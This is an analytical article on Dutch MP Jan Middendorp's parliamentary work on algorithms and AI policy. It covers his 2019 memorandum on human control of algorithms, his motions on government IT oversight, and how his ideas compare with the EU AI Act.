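# Jan Middendorp's work on algorithms and AI policy in the Dutch parliament

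## Who Jan Middendorp is and what a Dutch member of parliament can do

Jan Middendorp (born 26 December 1975) is a Dutch politician who sat in the House of Representatives from 2017 to 2021. The House (Tweede Kamer) is the directly elected lower house of the Dutch parliament and has 150 seats. Middendorp represented the People's Party for Freedom and Democracy (VVD), a conservative-liberal party that led the government throughout his term, and was its spokesperson on digitalisation. His main paper on the subject, *Menselijke grip op algoritmen* ("Human grip on algorithms", 2019), proposes ways to keep people in control of algorithms.

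He came to politics from banking. In the *Ledenraadpleging Tweede Kamerverkiezingen 2017*, which presented the VVD's candidates to its members, he listed posts at SNS Bank, Rothschild and ABN AMRO and degrees in economics and geology. He wrote about sound public finances and a government that wastes no money, and did not mention technology. One of his early digital proposals fits that background. In October 2018 the House adopted his motion asking the cabinet to study a national inspectorate for digitalisation, which he saw as a counterpart to the inspectorate that oversees ministries' budgets, according to the trade publication Computable (2018). Computable described him as new to the ICT portfolio, though he had already spoken for the VVD in an ICT debate the previous winter.

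Middendorp was involved in Labour politics before he joined the VVD. Khadija Arib, the Speaker of the House, recalled at the farewell to departing members that he came from a Labour family and that she knew him from Niet Nix, a group of young Labour reformers in which he had been active (Tweede Kamer, *Afscheid vertrekkende leden*, 2021).

Middendorp joined the House that was elected on 15 March 2017 and first met on 23 March. Early in 2018, in the debate recorded as the Tweede Kamer's *ICT-ontwikkelingen*, he referred to conversations over "the past ten months" (translated), which fits a start in March 2017. That House last met on 30 March 2021, and its successor took over the next day. Middendorp had just won an award as IT politician of the year, and his public record on AI ends at that point.

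### A coalition member in a divided field

From October 2017, four parties supported the cabinet (the ministers and state secretaries who together form the government). They were the VVD, the Christian Democrats of the CDA, the social-liberals of D66 and the ChristenUnie, and they began with 76 of the 150 seats. Middendorp's frequent partners on digital matters, Kees Verhoeven of D66 and Harry van der Molen of the CDA, both belonged to coalition parties. When Middendorp asked the cabinet for something, he was asking political allies, and usually for something they could accept.

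Several members of the cabinet shared responsibility for digital policy, as the agenda of a committee debate on 10 December 2020 illustrates. The agenda, printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2021), lists 23 letters from four cabinet members. Raymond Knops, the state secretary (a junior minister) at the Interior Ministry, who dealt with digital government and government IT projects, sent nine. The Interior Minister sent four. Sander Dekker, the Minister for Legal Protection, sent eight, including all the letters on algorithms. The Minister of Justice and Security sent two, one of them on how the cabinet's digital plans fitted together. The Minister of Health was responsible for the coronavirus app, which was also discussed that morning.

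The House had divided its committees in the same way. Verhoeven told the meeting that he had sat through four debates with a digital component that week, in four different committees, and that the same subjects kept coming up. The EU court ruling on data transfers known as Schrems II had come up twice, and so had a hack of the municipality of Hof van Twente. Middendorp said his impression was that asking one ministry after another for supervision, or for a separate law or amendment each time, did not work very well. Knops was more optimistic. He took the presence of two cabinet members at one table as a sign that the fragmentation was shrinking, and said that hardly any letter now carried only one signature.

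Middendorp also recalled that four years earlier these debates usually began with two members of the House. He was rounding up, since he had been a member for less than four years. No attendance figures confirm the remark, but the turnout that day gives it some support. Four members spoke, and one of them, Nevin Özütok of the green-left party GroenLinks, left for another meeting after her turn.

### What each instrument can force

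An individual member of the Dutch parliament has a right to information from the cabinet. Article 68 of the constitution requires ministers to answer members' questions unless an answer would conflict with the interests of the state. For almost everything else, a member needs a majority, and even a majority legally binds the cabinet only when it changes a law or a budget.

Written questions rest directly on that right. A member can send them without anyone else's support, and under the House's rules the minister should reply within three weeks, though it can take much longer. In *Vragen van het lid Rajkowski* (2024), the VVD member Queeny Rajkowski asked about a letter from employees who called OpenAI reckless. She submitted her questions on 10 June 2024, and Minister Dirk Beljaarts answered on 9 September, thirteen weeks later, with a change of cabinet and a summer recess in between. The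 reply commits the minister only to what it contains, but questions can still put a subject on a minister's agenda. Middendorp said that the Netherlands had raised Schrems II at an EU summit partly in response to questions from the VVD, which is his own account of his party's influence.

In a committee debate a member can press further, because the minister has to respond on the spot. Members don't vote in these debates, but they can get a figure or a promise on the record, and ministers generally try to keep such promises because the House keeps track of them. Speaking time is short. In one debate in December 2020, each member had four minutes and a limited number of interruptions. Middendorp asked how many people worked at the office that reviews government IT projects, and Knops replied that it had filled 16 full-time posts and was growing towards 25.

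A member who wants a vote asks for a short follow-up in the full House, with two minutes' speaking time, and tables a motion there. A motion is a brief text in which the House asks the cabinet to do something or states an opinion. Four other members must support its introduction, which can be difficult when few attend. The Tweede Kamer's *Digitale Overheid* (2019) records that at one such follow-up, on 29 May 2019, the chair remarked with relief that Özütok had just walked in, which meant at least five members were present.

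The minister then advises the House. He can leave the judgement to the members, which in practice means approval, or advise against the motion. He can also ask the mover to hold it over, which postpones the vote. In the same debate, Knops asked Verhoeven to do this with a motion on supervising the government's algorithms. He called the motion sympathetic but wanted Verhoeven to wait for a letter that Knops was preparing with Dekker. When Verhoeven hesitated and the chair insisted on a verdict, Knops said he then had to advise against it. Verhoeven complained that this would be his third motion on hold, but he held it over six days later.

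An adopted motion does not legally bind the cabinet. A minister may decline to carry it out, or carry it out narrowly, but has to defend that choice to the majority that passed it. Motions carry political weight because, by convention, a minister who loses the confidence of the House resigns. Members seldom want to force a resignation over an IT question, especially members of the coalition.

A member can set out proposals more fully in an initiative memorandum (*initiatiefnota*), a policy paper that is not a bill but whose proposals the House can endorse. Verhoeven said in December 2020 that other members usually send in written questions, the author answers them, and a debate follows in which members can table motions on the proposals. Without that debate, a memorandum gets a cabinet reply and some attention, but the House never takes a position on it.

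Eighteen months after Middendorp submitted his own memorandum, Verhoeven asked whether the House had ever dealt with it. The chair thought it had, and sent the clerk to check. Middendorp conceded that no committee had debated it in what he called the formal, old-fashioned sense, but he pointed to the cabinet's extensive reply and to the many debates in which the paper had come up. He added that the memorandum was with the committee for Justice and Security, of which he was not a member. Verhoeven countered that members who drop the formal procedures because they feel innovative weaken their own role as a check on the cabinet, and he urged Middendorp to get the paper on the agenda for debate. By the end of the exchange, Middendorp supported the idea.

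Verhoeven's argument was the stronger one. In the memorandum's file, paper no. 5 is a letter by Dekker of 15 October 2020, and no. 6 is Rajkowski's *Brief van het lid Rajkowski houdende overname en intrekkeing van de initiatiefnota* (2022), in which she took over her departed colleague's paper and withdrew it. If the memorandum had been debated in between, the report of the debate would normally have had its own number. The cabinet did act on algorithms in the meantime, as Middendorp said, but without a House vote on his proposals.

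An earlier memorandum by Middendorp and Verhoeven proposed an online identity for citizens and more control over their own data. It did get a debate, with motions, and led to an amendment to the Digital Government Act. An amendment changes the text of a bill, so the cabinet has to comply with it once the bill becomes law. In December 2020 the bill had passed the House but was still waiting in the Senate, and a working group of several ministries was still preparing proposals for a second part of the law.

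### The motion on the Bureau ICT-toetsing

Middendorp's motion of 29 May 2019 on the Bureau ICT-toetsing (BIT) can be followed from start to finish. The BIT reviewed the risks and prospects of government IT projects above five million euros. It originated with the Elias committee, a parliamentary inquiry that had looked into failing projects in 2014. It started work within the Interior Ministry in 2015, with a five-year mandate. The original plan was for the ministries' own chief information officers to eventually take over its work.

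Early in 2019 the BIT seemed unlikely to get a second term, Computable later recalled. Members from coalition and opposition objected, and complained that ministries dismissed the office's critical reports too easily. Knops gave way in committee. According to Computable, he promised there that the BIT would continue and that its funding was secure, months before he had planned to decide. The immediate danger had therefore passed when Middendorp tabled his motion, but it was still undecided where the office would sit and who would direct it.

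Middendorp's motion on the BIT was modest. Knops was already analysing possible positions for the office, and the motion, co-signed by Van der Molen and Verhoeven, asked him to include its independence, staffing and direction, as well as the House's access to the office and its findings. It also asked for a letter setting out the options before Prinsjesdag, the day in September when the cabinet presents its budget. Knops left the judgement to the House, adding only that the list need not be exhaustive. On 4 June every party voted in favour, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Digitale Overheid* (2019). A companion motion by Van der Molen, which asked the cabinet to look at a legal basis for the BIT, also passed unanimously.

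Prinsjesdag fell on 17 September that year. Knops's answer, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2019), bears the date 20 September. He set out three options:

- The BIT could stay part of a ministry, either the Interior Ministry or another one.
- It could become a more independent body within central government, for instance an advisory council.
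- It could move outside central government altogether, as or within one of the High Councils of State, which answer to no minister and report directly to the House.

His criteria included independence, direction and the House's access. He left out staffing because he thought it would need attention whichever option he chose. He made no choice because he first wanted the results of studies still under way, including one on a digitalisation inspectorate that the House had requested through Middendorp's 2018 motion.

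The decision to make the BIT a permanent, independent advisory body with a basis in law came on 20 December 2019. *Wetsvoorstel Adviescollege ICT-Toetsing*, an explanatory paper for the bill from Internetconsultatie.nl, presents this as the response to three evaluations, all of which had found that the BIT improved the management of IT projects.

The motion probably did less than the unanimous vote suggests. It set a deadline, which Knops missed by three days, and it added the House's access to the office to his analysis. Knops had already made the promise that saved the BIT, and the motion turned that concession into a written request from the whole House. The stated reasons for the office's final form came from the evaluations. Pressure from the House very likely did matter, given how the office's prospects had changed since the start of the year, but most of it came in committee, where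 members don't vote.

The new body, the Adviescollege ICT-toetsing, began on 1 January 2021, one day after the BIT's extended mandate ran out. There was no time to pass a law, so the cabinet set it up by ministerial decision. Computable reported that it gained the right to publish a postscript when a minister responded to its advice. It still had to choose which projects to review, because there were more than its staff could handle. About two years after the decision, Knops was still writing to the House about the importance of a legal basis.

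### Middendorp's main acts on algorithms

- **29 May 2019:** submits the memorandum "Human grip on algorithms".
- **29 May 2019:** co-signs the motion for a temporary committee on digitalisation, which the House adopts on 4 June.
- **Parliamentary year 2019–2020:** tables an amended motion on government algorithms.
- **2020:** signs the temporary committee's final report, by Buitenweg, Verhoeven and colleagues (2020).
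- **10 December 2020:** asks Dekker, in what he expects to be his last committee debate on digitalisation, whether the cabinet's work on algorithms will yield results in time for the next coalition talks.

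## What Middendorp meant by human grip on algorithms

Middendorp did not formally define "human grip" in his 2019 memorandum, but his proposals make the meaning fairly clear. People should know when an organisation has used an algorithm to make a decision about them, and roughly how it works. They should have a say in which algorithms they accept. Organisations should report on the results, and a supervisor should make sure they do. This control would belong mostly to society as a whole, and Middendorp did not propose involving a person in every decision.

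The Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2019) contains written questions that five party groups put to Middendorp in September 2019. The CDA asked whether human grip included a right to have a person step in and, if so, why the memorandum left it out.

### Algorithms, harms and rights

Middendorp defined algorithms as instructions, given in advance, for taking decisions automatically, with or without human involvement. His definition has four elements: the data, the digital system they go into, the decision or measure it produces, and the impact on people. He illustrated it with *boerenkoolstamppot*, a Dutch dish of mashed potatoes and kale. The vegetables are the input, the recipe is the algorithm and the finished dish is the output. The impact is that people digest the dish more easily than the raw ingredients.

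Impact is the element that matters for policy, but it excludes few algorithms. Middendorp mentioned the millions of algorithms in household appliances, which make life easier and need no attention from politicians. The CDA therefore asked which algorithms he wanted to control. In its reply, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming en de Staatssecretarissen van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2020), the cabinet used an equally broad definition because some risks, such as someone entering wrong information, arise with every kind of algorithm.

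Middendorp distinguished algorithms that follow fixed decision rules from self-learning ones, whose rules can change over time without human influence. He reserved the term artificial intelligence for the second group. This distinction doesn't account for the many AI models that learn their rules from data before anyone uses them and stay the same afterwards. Nobody wrote those rules, and they can be very hard to explain. The cabinet's distinction fits these models better, because it separated algorithms that translate a regulation step by step, such as a decision tree for permits, from algorithms that make predictions based on earlier cases.

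The memorandum lists five harms: dehumanisation, discrimination, less freedom of choice, unequal opportunity and loss of privacy. Middendorp did not define them, but he gave examples of what worried him. A public body tells someone that the computer does not allow something. A computer instead of a doctor decides to end a patient's treatment. A woman misses out on a government job because a hidden mechanism selects only men. A customer searches an online bookshop for books on vaccination, and an algorithm determines whether the results are for or against vaccination. He also asked whether an algorithm that protects society against identity fraud may be used to protect a company against its own business risks.

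His starting point was that people should have the same fundamental rights online as offline. Existing law comes first, and new rules are needed only where the use of algorithms reaches or crosses the limits of that law. This principle is clear for discrimination, since an employer may not reject applicants because they are women, whether a manager or a program makes the decision. It helps less where there is no offline equivalent. Booksellers have always chosen what to put in the window, but they could not arrange a different window for every passer-by, as an online shop can for its visitors.

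Middendorp applied the principle to companies as well as the state. He wrote that individuals traditionally needed protection against the state, but that large technology companies now have at least as much access to personal data. The CDA asked whether he wanted to treat the two alike, given that the state has a duty to protect its citizens. D66 called his neglect of data a major omission, since an algorithm trained on biased or outdated data can discriminate even if the algorithm itself is sound. That was a little harsh, because he did want openness about the data algorithms use, though he didn't say how to check its quality.

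### The case for meaningful transparency

Middendorp argued for "meaningful" transparency in four steps:

1. A government decision made by a computer must meet the same legal requirements as one made by an official. If the authority cannot make it understandable, a court can annul it. He cited a 2017 ruling by the Council of State, the highest administrative court, on AERIUS, the software that calculates nitrogen deposits.
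2. People accept a decision more readily when they know that an algorithm was involved and on what basis it decided.
3. Full openness about code and data is impossible or undesirable more often than not.
4. A simplified explanation or an illustration can tell people more than the source code of a complicated algorithm.

He concluded that the law should not always require organisations to publish everything in advance. When organisations cannot publish everything, they should tell people that they used an algorithm, what the decision was based on and, in simplified form, how it was reached.

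The second step is an empirical claim, and he cited no research for it. Acceptance is also a doubtful goal when the decision is wrong, because a reassuring explanation may stop people from objecting.

Most of the argument depends on the third step, for which he gave four reasons. Publication can endanger security and privacy. It can force companies to reveal commercially sensitive information, which would discourage innovation. It can help people get around the rules in public services. And it is of little use with AI, presumably because the code of a self-learning system doesn't show why the system reached a particular result.

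These are reasonable objections to publishing code, but much weaker ones to letting a court, a supervisor or an independent researcher examine it in confidence. GroenLinks asked what would happen to expert research into discrimination if a company could translate its own algorithm into a "meaningful" version and leave out crucial information. The SP, a left-wing opposition party, asked who would have to prove that something was a trade secret, and the CDA asked who would decide what counted as meaningful. Middendorp needed an answer for his own argument too, because he expected technically skilled people to make court cases easier by recalculating algorithms, which they cannot do from an illustration.

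#### A refused benefit and a refused job

Suppose a municipality refuses someone a benefit using software that applies fixed rules about income and household. Meaningful transparency works well here. In its letter, the municipality can state that a computer made the decision, list the income and address it used, and show the steps. If the address is out of date, the applicant can see this and object. There is little reason for secrecy, since the conditions for a benefit are already in the law.

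It is harder if the software selects recipients for a fraud check. Publishing the criteria could help people avoid detection, as Middendorp feared, but keeping them secret can hide an unlawful criterion. In the December 2020 debate, recorded by the Tweede Kamer, Verhoeven mentioned a probation service that had used postcodes to predict reoffending, and police in Roermond who had used ethnicity and nationality in their algorithms. A general statement that the software looks at "personal characteristics" would not have revealed either practice.

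An employer may truthfully tell a rejected job applicant that its program looked at education and work experience, even though the program ranks women lower because it learned from years in which the employer hired mostly men. This pattern shows only when someone compares the results for many applicants. The SP raised this point when it asked how a consumer could know whether an algorithm disadvantaged only them or a whole group. As part of his plan for supervision, Middendorp proposed that organisations report on the results of their algorithms. In this case, such reports would offer more than an individual explanation.

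#### Does the GDPR already forbid black boxes?

Middendorp read the EU's GDPR as already banning "black box" algorithms, whose results nobody can trace back to their origin. He combined this with the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects, and concluded that algorithms that use AI or no longer allow human control "cannot be used" (translated).

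Middendorp's claim that the GDPR bans untraceable results goes too far. He put the ban in quotation marks and attributed it to article 12, but that article is about informing people clearly and contains no such ban. His footnote refers to a letter from the Minister for Legal Protection. The rule on automated decisions is in article 22 and has exceptions, for instance where a law allows such decisions, as the cabinet pointed out in its reply. His reading also fits badly with the rest of the memorandum, which argues that publishing the code of AI with untraceable results yields little and asks for room to innovate with it. There would be little point in either if the law banned such AI.

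In its own, milder guidelines, the cabinet said that public bodies should, as a starting point, avoid algorithms too complex to explain reasonably. In December 2020 Özütok asked for a ban on self-learning algorithms in government tasks, and Dekker replied that the test should be whether an algorithm can be explained, regardless of whether it learns. His example was software that tells harmless moles from malignant ones, which he considered perfectly explainable. It was a poor example because such software usually relies on neural networks, which the cabinet had named eight months earlier as systems whose output is not always easy to explain.

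Later case law gives Middendorp some support on a narrower point. In a Tweede Kamer debate, NSC MP Six Dijkstra cited an EU court ruling on automated credit scores and the government lawyer's advice based on it. According to that advice, opaque algorithmic risk profiles are very probably illegal if no law provides for them, so opacity alone does not make a system unlawful.

### The online passport

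Transparency lets people learn about algorithms but not refuse them, so Middendorp suggested an online passport in three colours. With a green passport, you agree to the terms of services that use algorithms. With a yellow one, you refuse certain algorithms. With a red one, you refuse all algorithms that use your personal data, which could mean losing access to many innovative services. He called this a simplified example and left the number of options open. He wanted people to choose once, instead of facing a new cookie notice or long user agreement at every website.

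The idea grew out of *Online identiteit en regie op persoonsgegevens* (Middendorp and Verhoeven, 2018), which proposed an online identity for people's contact with public bodies. It would combine a secure login, a digital contact address and a personal "digital vault" with frequently used data such as name, age, marital status and address. Public bodies would have to take these data from the vault instead of keeping and exchanging copies. People could then check for errors in one place, and could eventually indicate which data they wanted to share. At the time, a municipality that processed a change of address badly could leave someone with a huge tax bill, and such errors could go unnoticed for years.

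The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een notaoverleg* (2018) records the debate on this plan. Middendorp compared the plan to a post office with lockers, where everyone can look into their own locker and every public body must use what is in it. Van der Molen, who had once worked for a bank, pointed out that a bank's safe-deposit boxes all sit behind one door. Middendorp answered that he did not want a single central store, and that a good hacker could already look around in the existing population register. This answer mostly conceded the risk. Ronald van Raak of the SP doubted the timing, because the renewal of the register had just failed. Middendorp wanted to build the online identity in small steps, alongside the repairs to the existing systems.

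Knops had rejected the vault, partly because data kept in one place would be more vulnerable. Koerhuis and Den Boer (2018) nevertheless asked the cabinet in a motion to study it. The cabinet replied in a policy letter, published by the Tweede Kamer, that it would develop the existing website MijnOverheid into a place where people could view their data, have errors corrected and exercise more control.

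The passport extended the idea of one place for control from government to companies, and from data to algorithms, which raised new problems. D66, the party of Middendorp's former co-author Verhoeven, asked whether companies could turn away people with a particular colour. GroenLinks doubted that red was a free choice if it shut people out of many services, and the SP thought that nobody should be excluded for choosing it. The memorandum's only answer is competition, since people can look for an alternative if small companies get room to grow. That can't work for public services because, as Middendorp and Verhoeven had written in 2018, people cannot cancel their contact with the government as they can with a company.

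The cabinet rejected the passport in April 2020, giving legal grounds in its reply in the Tweede Kamer. Under the GDPR, consent must be sufficiently informed and given for a specific purpose. A single consent to many types of algorithm, used by many organisations for many purposes, meets neither condition. Organisations would still have to inform people each time they processed their data, so the passport would save less effort than it seemed to.

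The cabinet also objected that some algorithms use no personal data, in which case the GDPR does not require consent. Its other objection was that consent is only one of six possible legal grounds for using personal data. Public bodies usually rely on a different one, that they need the data for their public task, so a red passport would not have stopped the tax authority from using an algorithm.

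The argument about informed consent rules out the green passport but not the red one, because refusing is not consenting. The GDPR allows people to object to some uses of their data by automated means. A general signal of refusal, sent to companies that need consent, could have survived the cabinet's criticism. The cabinet did not discuss this version, and Middendorp had not separated it from the rest.

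### European cooperation without uniform rules

Middendorp accepted that algorithms cross borders and that European countries must cooperate on them, but he objected to uniform rules. A regulation written for large technology companies could "at the push of a button" (translated) also apply to hundreds of thousands of small European businesses, and he wanted lawmakers to remember the difference between a multinational and the baker on the corner. He also feared that the EU would gain powers that member states had never allowed it in the physical world. He therefore wanted the Netherlands to build up its own expertise, which would also strengthen its negotiating position in Brussels. He asked the cabinet to find out where European standards were needed and where national ones would be enough.

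Middendorp wrote that Dutch law could take precedence over the GDPR where personal data were concerned, but an EU regulation overrides conflicting national law, and member states can deviate only where the regulation lets them. GroenLinks questioned his wish to spare small firms, asking whether they would face lower requirements and even be excused from putting people above computers. Being wrongly rejected by an algorithm affects a person the same way whatever the size of the company.

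The cabinet shared his concern for small firms but disagreed with him about who should make the rules. It wanted any further rules for business to come from Europe, because many business processes cross borders. A separate Dutch supervisor for companies might conflict with the free movement of personal data, since firms active in the Netherlands would face extra rules and an extra authority. Which approach burdens a firm less depends on where it sells. A small software company with customers in five countries is better off with one set of rules than with five, while a baker who sells only in his own town gains nothing from harmonisation and still has to comply.

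The European Commission published its white paper on AI in February 2020, and Middendorp's own opinion of it is not on record. The closest evidence is a set of questions from the VVD group in the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2020). The group referred to his memorandum, suggested that a Dutch task force on algorithms could also help the country take a position in the European discussion, and asked when the Commission would make its risk-based approach more concrete. The questions fit his views, but they were submitted in the group's name, and the VVD had other spokespeople on AI, including Dennis Wiersma, who represented it in a committee debate on the subject recorded by the Tweede Kamer.

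In the December 2020 debate recorded by the Tweede Kamer, Middendorp said he hoped the Netherlands was pressing for risk-based regulation in Europe. He had sometimes called the alternative, trying to control everything, a new kind of top-down "data socialism" (translated). Dekker confirmed that risk-based regulation was the Dutch position. Middendorp added that a good Dutch framework would give the country something to offer in the European discussions, much as he had argued in 2019.

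Data transfers were his example of what could go wrong. In the Schrems II ruling of July 2020, the EU's highest court had struck down the main arrangement for sending personal data to the United States and set strict conditions for other transfers. He said large and small companies kept calling him about it. He found the European Commission's guidance realistic, but thought the European Data Protection Board, in which the national privacy regulators work together, had abandoned the risk-based approach. He wondered whether a regulator was filling a vacuum.

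Dekker disagreed. He said the Board asked companies to establish which data went where and whether the receiving country's law gave enough protection, especially against access by its government. Companies needed extra measures only if it did not. Both men had a point. The Board did ask for an assessment of each transfer, but its draft also told companies not to rely on how likely foreign authorities were to seek access. For a small firm with harmless customer data, the risk depends mostly on that likelihood.

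### A comparison with the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, after Middendorp had left the House, and he has no documented view of it. This section therefore compares his ideas with the content of the Act. It does not cover the practical effect of the rules for high-risk systems, which were originally due to apply from August 2026 but which the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone.

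The Act is closest to his memorandum in its rules on transparency. It does not require companies to publish their source code. Organisations that use high-risk AI for decisions about people must tell them so, and anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask for a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role. Systems for recruitment and for deciding on public benefits generally count as high-risk. The Act also fills a gap he left by letting supervisors demand access to the source code under certain conditions.

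The Act's scope is narrower than Middendorp's. Software that only carries out rules written by people is not AI under the Act, so a program that refuses a benefit on fixed criteria falls outside it, although such a program can cause several of the harms he listed. The Act has no general ban on black boxes and nothing like the online passport. It does require providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output, and to design them so that people can oversee them.

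The Act differs most from his ideas in its timing and reach. Providers must check high-risk systems before putting them on the market, whereas he wanted to concentrate on results afterwards. It also applies directly in every member state, to small firms as well as large ones, though small firms get simpler documentation and lower maximum fines. VNO-NCW en MKB-Nederland, the Dutch federations of employers and of small and medium-sized firms, did not share his fear of uniform rules in this case. They wrote in 2024 that they had supported the Act, and described its harmonised rules as the foundation for using AI responsibly.

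## Who should supervise algorithms, and how

Middendorp wanted supervisors to look mainly at what algorithms had done. In his 2019 memorandum, he proposed treating algorithms much like the finances of companies and public bodies, which account for their money in a yearly report that an accountant checks. The proposal also included some elements of how the financial sector manages risk.

### Reports, accountants and a small supervisor

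The scheme works as follows:

1. An organisation that uses algorithms reports on them, preferably in its annual report. It names the high-risk ones, describes the risks to people, explains its internal controls and gives the results its algorithms produced.
2. Outside parties, such as accountants, look along. They could issue an "in control" statement like the ones they already attach to annual reports.
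3. A public algorithm supervisor enforces the reporting and spreads knowledge within government.

Existing supervisors would keep their responsibilities. The Data Protection Authority would still deal with personal data, for example, and the consumer and market authority ACM with competition. Middendorp wanted the new supervisor to fill a gap he saw where consumer protection, data, identity and privacy overlap. He expected it to be small. A government taskforce, paid for from existing budgets, would work out the details. He called intervention a last resort, but did not say who would intervene or with what powers.

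The plan was cheap and built on routines that organisations already had. An organisation that has to publish results must first collect them, and may find a problem before anyone else does. But each organisation would also decide which of its own algorithms were high-risk, until a supervisor disagreed. The comparison with accounting has another weakness. An accountant can test a profit figure against detailed standards that the profession has refined over decades. In 2019 no comparable standards existed for whether an algorithm treated people fairly, so an accountant could confirm little more than that a procedure existed and that staff had followed it.

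### Amsterdam and the case against checking in advance

Supervision can take place before an algorithm is used, continuously, or afterwards. Middendorp thought the outcomes could be specified in detail beforehand only in theory. There are too many algorithms, their number grows very fast, and the rules of a self-learning system can change after the check. Assessing them all would require an enormous staff and create too much paperwork for organisations. In a footnote he added that doing so would take a "super-algorithm" (translated).

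Middendorp's example of the wrong approach was Amsterdam, which had announced plans to check algorithms, including those of other organisations, for undesirable decisions. In March 2019 he and his VVD colleague Van den Bosch asked Knops in writing whether he agreed that individual municipalities should not decide which companies to keep out because of their algorithms. *Vragen van de leden Middendorp en Van den Bosch* (2019) contains their questions and the answers.

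Knops disagreed in his reply of 7 June, nine days after Middendorp had submitted the memorandum. He wrote that Amsterdam wanted to start with algorithms it had built or bought itself, that it was free to do so, and that others could learn from its audits. He added that municipalities have their own powers to make rules for companies, and that firms operating nationally have to obey them too. He mentioned holiday rentals and transport, where companies already need a permit or concession from the city. He welcomed municipalities' making their own digital plans.

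In the memorandum Middendorp called the Amsterdam approach unworkable. He argued that politicians would be tempted to build ideological choices into algorithms, such as whether to favour freedom or equality, and would have to revise the algorithms whenever an election changed the majority. This objection is fair against a city that writes its political programme into other people's software, but weak against a check for unlawful discrimination, because the ban on discrimination does not change with the city council.

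The argument that there are too many algorithms to check before use is also weaker than it looks, because hardly anyone needs to check them all. Middendorp himself wanted to select algorithms by risk. If an organisation can pick out its high-risk algorithms for an annual report, it can pick out the same ones for a check before use, which is roughly what the AI Act later required. His better argument is that systems can change after the check, but that is a reason to check them again, not to skip the first check.

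### An inspectorate for government IT

Before he proposed an algorithm supervisor, Middendorp asked for a national inspectorate for digitalisation. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Begroting Binnenlandse Zaken 2019* (2018), his *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Middendorp* (2018) passed on 30 October 2018, and only the SP and the PVV, a right-wing populist party, voted against it.

Middendorp presented this inspectorate as a remedy for failed IT projects, Computable reported, and imagined a team of top specialists who would share knowledge and work in short cycles. It would not have supervised algorithms as such. In the memorandum, he suggested only that the cabinet consider what it could contribute to his plans for algorithms.

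Middendorp had asked for the study's results before the Interior Ministry's annual report on 2018, which came out in May 2019. The study was still running on 3 December, when he tabled a follow-up, *Motie van het lid Middendorp* (2019). In it, he compared the inspectorate's role with budget management, which has its own law, the Government Accounts Act. Knops had meanwhile teased him in committee for requesting a new inspectorate when, as a liberal, he wanted a small government.

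### Results or data

The House took its own position on algorithms in June 2019, with Middendorp's party on the losing side. On 29 May, the day Middendorp submitted the memorandum, Verhoeven and Van der Molen had tabled the motion that Knops wanted them to hold over. In *Motie van de leden Verhoeven en Van der Molen* (2019), they asked for a guideline on government algorithms with potentially far-reaching consequences for civil rights. It had to include an impact analysis of both the algorithm and the dataset, and the way authorities would make these public. They also asked for a proposal for supervision that covered the datasets. In a debate recorded by the Tweede Kamer, Van der Molen later described it as a motion about a watchdog or authority for algorithms, although the text did not specify who would supervise them.

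The House adopted the motion on 18 June. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Digitale Overheid* (2019) lists ten parties in favour. The four coalition parties split evenly, with the VVD and the ChristenUnie voting against. The right-wing Forum voor Democratie (FvD) also voted against.

Middendorp explained his vote two days later, in a committee meeting on the Interior Ministry's annual report. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een wetgevingsoverleg* (2019), he said that the VVD supported 90 per cent of the motion. He too wanted guidelines beforehand and supervision afterwards, but he objected to supervising data because he feared it could lead to more IT problems. He asked whether a supervisor had to go back over all the input data once the algorithms had run and people had received their services. He also found it odd that the House had voted on such a major subject without debating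 it.

Knops did not want to answer the question about data in what he called two minutes of a committee meeting. He thought the subject deserved its own debate, after a letter that the cabinet would send before 1 October.

Middendorp didn't explain how supervising data would cause IT problems. His question is reasonable for an algorithm that follows fixed rules, because a supervisor can learn a lot by comparing the rules with the results. It is less suitable for a system that has learned its rules from data, since an error or prejudice in the data can become part of the rules. In the memorandum, he had cited the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill before the US Congress, as containing similar proposals. That bill would have required companies to assess high-risk systems, including their training data, for bias, and in this respect it was closer to Verhoeven's motion.

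At the end of the meeting Middendorp tabled a motion with Nico Drost of the ChristenUnie, the other coalition party that had voted against. In *Motie van de leden Middendorp en Drost* (2019) they accepted that there would be a guideline and asked the cabinet to include selection by risk, internal risk control, reporting to society, and room for innovation in public services. They also wanted the proposal for supervision to take explicit account of the results of algorithms. The motion does not mention datasets or impact analysis.

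Knops left the judgement to the House. On 25 June every party except FvD voted for the motion, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Jaarverslag en slotwet van het ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2019). The wide support is not surprising, since a party that wanted supervisors to examine data had no reason to oppose their examining results as well. The new motion also did not cancel the old one, so the cabinet now had to consider both.

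In September a second *Motie van de leden Verhoeven en Van der Molen* (2019) went further and proposed that authorities must notify the supervisor of far-reaching algorithms. Its stated reason was that the government did not have a clear view of which algorithms its own organisations were using. Middendorp's scheme had the same gap, because a supervisor that depends on annual reports learns of an algorithm only if the organisation mentions it.

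### The cabinet's refusal

On 6 June 2019, the House asked for a response to the memorandum. The cabinet did not reply until 20 April 2020, when it rejected a separate algorithm supervisor. Its main objection to such a supervisor for companies was that an extra Dutch authority might conflict with the free movement of data in Europe.

Consultants who studied the supervision of government algorithms had advised against a separate supervisor for the time being. They agreed that algorithms call for special expertise. But authorities use algorithms for tasks such as paying benefits or inspecting food, and the consultants thought the supervisor already overseeing a task could best judge the algorithm in its context. They recommended checking after two years whether supervising algorithms had become a normal part of existing supervisors' work.

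This is a good argument against taking algorithms away from the existing supervisors, but Middendorp had not proposed that. It is less convincing against the small additional body he proposed, which was meant to set up the reporting and share knowledge, because it was doubtful whether the existing supervisors had the expertise to do the work themselves.

The memorandum also moved slowly through the House. The committee for Justice and Security sent Middendorp its written questions on 18 September 2019, and he answered them on 10 June 2020 (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg*, 2020). The cabinet had turned down his main proposal seven weeks before he answered. When Verhoeven raised the matter on 10 December 2020, the chair thought the House had dealt with the memorandum, possibly because of this written exchange.

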